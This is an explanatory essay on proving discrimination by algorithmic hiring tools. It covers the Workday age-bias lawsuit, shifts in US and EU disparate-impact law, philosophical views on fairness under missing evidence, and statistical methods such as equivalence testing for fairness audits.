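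Workday objected that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the companies that use its software. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an agent can count as an "employer" under the federal discrimination laws. The judge, Rita Lin, reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly delegated part of the traditional work of hiring, including rejecting applicants, to its software. If the theory succeeds, a claimant could challenge one vendor instead of suing hundreds of employers.

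The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Judge Lin called the alleged use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants a unified policy, citing the contrast in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* between a common test and scattered decisions. But at this stage she was mainly considering whether the allegations were plausible. Workday had argued that Mobley should provide more evidence because the two sides had already exchanged some, but she refused to apply that higher standard.

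The order describes one feature, Candidate Skills Match, that compares a résumé with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it off. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics. Even if they do, the disparities Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics are not evidence about how Workday's own skills matching treats older people.

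HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. In March Judge Lin kept the age claims but dismissed the disability claims and some claims under California law, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). In June she let revised California claims proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question.

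On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. They present only Workday's arguments, but they show how little anyone has publicly measured.

| Question | What the claimants allege | Evidence, according to Workday |
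|---|---|---|
| Did Workday's AI assess them? | Yes | None for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 |
| Did older applicants do worse? | Yes | The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data exchanged in the case does not include it |
| Did the AI cause the difference? | Yes | The expert declined to give an opinion |

Repeated rejection is weak evidence of bias by itself. An applicant with a 2% chance of success at each job has a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, if the decisions are independent. Workday adds that claimants describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This gives some reason not to treat a rejection as proof of bias. But without comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants, Workday can't show that the software had no effect on the gap between them.

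Workday also says that the three features in dispute came from two different companies and that each customer configures its own. If so, the "unified policy" may be many practices, and Kim and Eisler's description of an algorithm as one identifiable process would not fit the case well. The missing ages are also a problem for their argument, because a right to inspect a company's records is of limited use if the company never recorded the relevant characteristic.

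Even proof of an age disparity would not decide the case, because the age law lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is generally easier than showing business necessity. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### What changed in federal enforcement

The EEOC supported Mobley when he first fought to keep his case from being dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency relied on its own guidance about AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

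The department went further on June 9, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, starts from the principle that the government may not pressure employers to discriminate by race. It argues that almost every job requirement affects some group disproportionately, so employers who fear lawsuits have a reason to balance their results by race. It cites New Haven's decision to discard its exam as an example. It concludes that the law is constitutional only if disparate impact is used to detect practices that likely reflect intentional discrimination.

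That conclusion would change all three stages. Applicants would have to identify the practice and allege specific facts about causation from the start of a case. Employers would need to show only a rational connection between the practice and a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and similar procedures are job-related. Applicants would have to prove that an alternative works equally well and costs no more. In the earlier comparison of two hiring tools, the employer could reject the alternative if it found 67 capable people instead of 68, or if it cost more to run.

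The office's reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court held the employer's requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that the lower courts' findings were controversial and that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Its presumption in favour of tests is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 law, in which Congress put the burden of proving a justification on employers after the Court had shifted it to workers. Eisler has argued separately that disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution. Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can overrule the office's opinion.

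The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It expressly excludes age discrimination, so it does not address the claim that more than 15,000 people have joined against Workday. The three stages come from the statute, so they would remain if the EEOC withdrew the Uniform Guidelines as planned, but the withdrawal would remove the most detailed official account of how employers can justify a test. The Office of Legal Counsel considers that account far too demanding, noting that the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study linking scores to performance.

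Applicants can still sue, but they can expect little help from federal agencies in investigating or paying for their cases. State law has become more important. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The rules also treat bias testing, or the absence of testing, as relevant evidence.

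### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines indirect discrimination as a neutral practice that "would put" people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Other directives use similar wording for sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Because the definition covers what a practice "would" do, a claimant can sometimes rely on how a rule works instead of statistics about its effects.

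EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women satisfied, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not look large enough by itself, but said a smaller disparity could count if it persisted for a long time. British judges later found the disparity large enough, but also found that the government had justified the rule.

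A claimant must first present facts from which a court could presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. This rule can help claimants when only the company knows how its software works. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system lowered the ranking of couriers who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time, whether or not they were on strike. Deliveroo had not explained how the ranking operated in practice, and the court found indirect discrimination without statistics on how many couriers had lost work. The company had already stopped using the system.

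A European defendant must also show that the practice was necessary, which includes showing that no less harmful option was available. An American applicant has to prove, at the third stage, that such an option existed. But European applicants need enough information to raise a presumption of discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the European Court of Justice held that a rejected candidate had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, although a court could take into account the employer's refusal to provide any information.

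## What missing evidence means for judgements of fairness

When evidence is missing in court, the rules on burden of proof determine who loses. Moral judgements have no agreed rules of that kind, so anyone who calls a hiring tool fair or unfair has to decide how to treat the missing evidence.

### One argument, premise by premise

The fact that a hiring tool passes fewer Black applicants doesn't by itself show that the tool is unfair. People often argue that it does, but they are usually also relying on most of the premises below, which the table applies to pymetrics.

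| Premise | Kind | Evidence about pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends a smaller share of Black applicants | Measurable | Adverse impact in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data |
| Black applicants lose interviews because of the tool | Measurable, given a comparison | None, because the records stop at the recommendation |
| The scores are a poor guide to who would do the job well | Measurable | None, because the researchers had no performance data |
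| Another method would find equally good staff with a smaller gap | Measurable | None |
| Unequal chances between racial groups matter morally | Normative | Data cannot settle this |
| The employer owes rejected applicants a justification | Normative | Data cannot settle this |

Suppose a hiring tool rejects Black applicants more often, and the only thing we don't know is whether its scores predict job performance. If they predict it no better than chance, the employer could choose applicants at random, hire equally good staff and have no racial gap on average. Almost any view of fairness would condemn the tool. If the scores predict performance very well, most of the people the tool rejects would have struggled in the job. People could still object that fewer Black applicants had the chance to prepare for it, which may be a serious injustice but is not obviously the employer's doing. Until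 someone checks, we can conclude only that the tool is unfair unless its scores predict job performance.

Other missing facts weaken the argument in different ways. If nobody recorded applicants' race, a critic can say only that the tool might produce a disparity. If nobody knows whether recruiters followed the recommendations, the tool may have harmed no one, even if the hiring process as a whole is unfair. If nobody has looked for an alternative, the employer may have to choose between a smaller gap and more capable staff, and people disagree about how much capability an employer should give up.

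Only the gap has been measured for pymetrics. Anyone who accepts the two normative premises can conclude that the employers with adverse impact owe applicants an explanation, but the evidence does not establish whether the tools were fair.

The question of cause is also partly normative. If a tool penalises long commutes in a segregated city, a researcher can estimate how much of the racial gap comes from commuting, but someone still has to decide whether that part counts as racial discrimination. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) gives this as a reason to doubt that causal models alone can identify discrimination.

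### Do the usual methods favour the status quo?

*The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* (Narayanan, 2022) argues that when evidence is missing, researchers tend to decide in favour of the institutions they study. Narayanan, a computer scientist who does quantitative research himself, begins with the null hypothesis, the assumption a researcher keeps unless the data give strong reason to reject it. In studies of discrimination, the null hypothesis is almost always that there is no discrimination.

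He points out that researchers could choose differently. When new COVID-19 variants appeared, some scientists said there was no evidence that vaccines worked against them, while others said there was no evidence that vaccines worked any less well. Both statements described the same lack of data but implied opposite advice. Similarly, when only about 1% of Fortune 500 chief executives are Black, a researcher could presume discrimination until someone demonstrates another cause.

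Narayanan also objects that companies suspected of discrimination usually control the data. When technology companies faced criticism for employing few Black and female engineers, they released figures for their whole workforce, which revealed little about engineering jobs.

Narayanan's third complaint is that most datasets record a single system at a single time, and so miss small disadvantages that accumulate. He illustrates this with a simple model of how a workforce that is 7% Black could have chief executives who are only 1% Black. The model assumes that it takes 20 years of quarterly reviews to reach the top, and that at each review a white employee scores 2.5% higher than an equally good Black colleague. If these advantages multiply, after 80 reviews the white employee is ahead by a factor of 1.025⁸⁰, or about 7.2, which is enough to account for the whole difference. He estimates that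 a researcher would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect a 2.5% bias.

The model shows that small biases could produce a large gap, but not that they did, and it assumes that every advantage carries forward in full for 20 years. Narayanan also overstates the problem when he calls such a bias practically invisible to quantitative methods, since a large company may well have tens of thousands of reviews. The greater obstacle is persuading the company to share them, which supports his complaint about access more than his complaint about statistics.

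Narayanan's main case study is a 2018 paper on Uber, some of whose authors worked for the company. Women drivers earned 7% less per hour than men. The paper attributed this to where they drove, how experienced they were and how fast they drove, and concluded that neither passengers nor Uber's algorithm discriminated. Narayanan replies that women may avoid some areas because they are unsafe, and may have less experience because harassment makes them quit. The paper mentioned that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform but did not investigate why.

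These explanations are plausible, but Narayanan doesn't have data for them either. Uber's formula could pay men and women equally for the same trip while women still earn less because of how passengers treat them. Harassment complaints and interviews with drivers who left would help establish whether passengers' behavior lowered women's earnings.

Narayanan believes that quantitative methods, as researchers now use them, do more harm than good. He supports this with examples rather than a survey of the field, and there are counterexamples. For instance, the IRS changed how it selected tax returns after a statistical study found that it audited Black taxpayers far more often than other taxpayers.

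He still wants researchers to measure, and he recommends following people for years, describing disparities before trying to explain them, and spending time with those affected. He praises a study of why people in New York City missed court dates for low-level offences. A major reason was the confusing summons form, and a clearer form with text-message reminders reduced missed dates. Checking whether a risk score was equally accurate for each race would not have revealed the problem with the form.

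Researchers can also depend less on a null hypothesis by reporting the range of gaps that fits their data. "Between 2 points in Black applicants' favour and 14 points against them" is much more informative than "no significant difference".

### Fairness to applicants or profit for employers

Kasy's argument that most fairness criteria encode the decision-maker's interests is clearest for a tool that predicts perfectly. Suppose 50 of group A's 100 applicants and 30 of group B's would be profitable to hire, and the tool selects exactly those 80. Its error rates are zero for both groups, and everyone it selects is profitable to hire. The tool satisfies several standard fairness criteria and maximises profit, but group B still gets 20 fewer jobs.

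Kasy proves that, with the base rates and selection rates held fixed, these criteria come closer to being met as profit approaches that perfect maximum. He excludes equal selection rates, the idea behind the impact ratio, because a profitable tool can violate that criterion badly.

But a tool can also satisfy some of the criteria without serving the employer. One that tossed a coin for each applicant would have equal error rates in both groups but would be useless for hiring. With a real tool, an employer might accept more mistakes about one group if correcting them cost money. Requiring equal error rates could then protect applicants at the employer's expense, so Kasy's description of the criteria is too sweeping.

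Kasy proposes measuring welfare instead. Suppose a job raises a typical group B applicant's income by $12,000 a year because they would otherwise be unemployed. It raises a typical group A applicant's income by only $3,000 because they have other offers. Moving one job from A to B would then increase applicants' combined income by $9,000 a year. If the move also cut the employer's profit by $2,000, someone would have to decide how much that loss matters. Kasy accepts that a measure of welfare could give some weight to profit.

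Estimating such effects requires a record of everything the tool considered and information about what later happened to all applicants, including those it rejected. Kasy would compare selected and rejected applicants who had the same recorded features. But with a strict cut-off, everyone with the same features gets the same decision, so there is nobody to compare. The employer would have to make some decisions at random, or the researcher would have to compare people close to the cut-off. The method also assumes that selecting one person doesn't affect anyone else, which is doubtful when applicants compete for the same jobs.

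Even perfect welfare data might miss some wrongs. If an employer rejects a woman because she is Black, the employer has wronged her even if she finds a better-paid job the next day. Kasy would still study discrimination as one of the mechanisms that produce inequality, but the woman's complaint does not depend on whether the rejection made her worse off.

### Racial stratification as the test

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, also look at consequences, but focus on the standing of racial groups in society. They consider the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, the existing hierarchy between groups. This can happen even when error rates are equal across groups. If a company promotes fewer Black employees because its managers are racist, a model that accurately predicts promotions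 will rank Black applicants lower. Car insurance prices based on credit scores may match expected claims and still leave poorer people, who are disproportionately Black, worse off.

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) argues that fairness research has become detached from the study of racism. For example, Black feminists and legal scholars developed the idea of intersectionality to explain how systems of oppression combine to affect Black women, but in fairness research the word often just means calculating results for combinations of race and sex. Watson-Daniels adds that scholars may have to spend their time defending the relevance of racism before they can study it, which also places a burden of proof on them.

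The structural view can justify treating groups differently. Kassam and Marino endorse a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to set a higher risk threshold for Black suspects than for white ones, because wrongful detention does more damage to Black communities. Hellman objects that a benefit to a group cannot make up for unfairness to some of its members. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. This reply is coherent, but it leaves open whether a policy could reduce racial stratification and still be unfair to someone.

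Whether a system worsens stratification is partly an empirical question. If a vendor's tool reached different cities in different years, researchers could compare how the gaps in employment, earnings and wealth between Black and white residents changed before and after it arrived. They would need to follow residents for years, including those who never applied.

The results could show that a tool does more or less harm than its impact ratio suggests. If a tool rejects 60% of both white and Black applicants, its impact ratio is 1. But if rejected white applicants find other work in three months and rejected Black applicants take nine, each rejected Black applicant loses three times as many months of pay. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.75, on the other hand, could reduce stratification if it replaced recruiters whose ratio was 0.5.

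One employer's tool would probably have too small an effect to detect in a city's wealth figures. The test is more practical for credit scores or for a vendor with hundreds of clients. It also needs a clearer standard, which more data would not provide. Kassam and Marino object both to systems that add to stratification and to those that perpetuate it. If the racial gap would be the same with or without a tool, the tool has not added to the gap, but one could still say that it perpetuates it.

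### Who should have to produce the evidence

Much of this evidence will be missing for years, so someone has to decide what employers may do in the meantime. A rule could allow employers to use a tool until there is evidence that it causes harm, or forbid its use until there is evidence that it does not create an unacceptable disparity.

| | Evidence of harm required | Evidence of safety required |
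|---|---|---|
| If there is no evidence | Employers may use the tool | Employers may not use it |
| Typical mistake | A harmful tool stays in use | A harmless or helpful tool stays out of use |
| Who pays for the mistake | Applicants it wrongly rejects, who may never find out | Employers, vendors and applicants whom the old process treats worse |
| Who has a reason to produce data | Critics, who rarely have access | Companies, which hold the records |

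The choice should depend partly on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a tool is harmful, H the cost of using it if it is, and B the benefit lost by forbidding it if it isn't. Forbidding it has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when:

p > B/(B + H)

If the harm would be four times as large as the lost benefit, a 20% chance of harm is enough to justify forbidding the tool. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. A tool that helps decide who goes to jail therefore needs a stricter rule than one that suggests which job advert to read first. Calculating the harm and the benefit requires moral judgements about whose losses count and by how much.

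The rule also affects how much evidence becomes available. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that if auditors presume a tool complies with the law, its owner has a reason to disclose as little as possible. If they presume it doesn't comply, the owner has a reason to disclose enough to convince them. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa has proposed a similar rule for hiring, under which employers would have to show that their practices are not discriminatory whenever the variables they use could cause adverse impact.

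This is a good argument for putting the burden on companies, but a rule that applies only to software would leave existing practices untested. Few employers have evidence that their recruiters are fair. In the field experiment on technology jobs, evaluators rated women lower than men until they saw AI scores. Banning the scoring tool for lack of evidence would have prolonged that disparity.

Employers can also gather the missing evidence by using a tool on a small scale. Amsterdam tried its welfare model on live applications and then abandoned it. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose four possible responses to an audit: reduce the disparity, collect more data, monitor the system, or take no immediate action. A trial is easier to justify if it is short and officials can reverse its mistakes. It is therefore easier to justify in hiring, where someone who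 loses an interview may get another, than in decisions about jail, where officials cannot give back the time a person has served.

### Why finding no disparity may mean very little

Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants in the long run. An audit of 100 people from each group has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. If half of all tools have a gap this large and the rest have none, a tool whose audit finds no significant gap still has about a 43% chance of having one. If the audit had included 1,000 people from each group, that chance would be less than 1%.

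A better way to test fairness is to assume that the gap is too large unless the data rule this out. Huang and Hooker (2026) recommend this method, called equivalence testing, in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. Drug regulators use it to check that two medicines work alike. The auditor decides in advance how large a gap is tolerable, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The system passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information". The invented audits below use a tolerance of 5 percentage points in either direction.

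| Applicants per group | Selection rates | 90% interval for the gap | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 50% | −12 to 12 points | No significant gap | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 8 to 16 points | Significant gap | Fail |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 1 to 3 points | Significant gap | Pass |

The smallest audit found no gap, but it can't rule out a gap of 12 points. The largest found a real gap that is small enough to tolerate under the 5-point limit. That limit is a moral or political choice. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also distinguishes a gap that an auditor can detect from one that is unacceptable.

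A large study can also be weak if it uses the wrong method. Huang and Hooker reanalysed data ProPublica published in 2017 on the prices 34 Illinois car insurers had quoted for one standard driver. To look for proxies, they checked whether the apparent effect of another variable on price changed once they accounted for the racial makeup of each zip code. The usual formula treats the estimates before and after this adjustment as independent, although they come from the same prices, and so overstates the margin of error. Under that formula, no insurer was flagged. Under the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough to flag 16. The data describe neighbourhoods instead of individual customers, and the industry disputes how ProPublica measured risk, so the results do not prove that any insurer discriminated. But an auditor who used the usual formula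 would have wrongly reported no sign of proxies.

Equivalence testing is difficult for small employers. With a selection rate of 50% and a 5-point tolerance, a tool with no gap would need about 1,700 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of passing. Few employers have that many for one position. Small employers could combine their records, but this might hide disparities in particular jobs.

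A small minority may never have enough applicants to prove harm. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be before a test can detect that a system disadvantages it. If the system rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, and the system must reject all of them, because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected by luck about 2.5% of the time. If only 20 people from a minority apply and the system rejects every one, their records can't establish that it treated them worse than anyone else. An auditor could add later years' applicants if the system stayed the same, or run a correspondence test.
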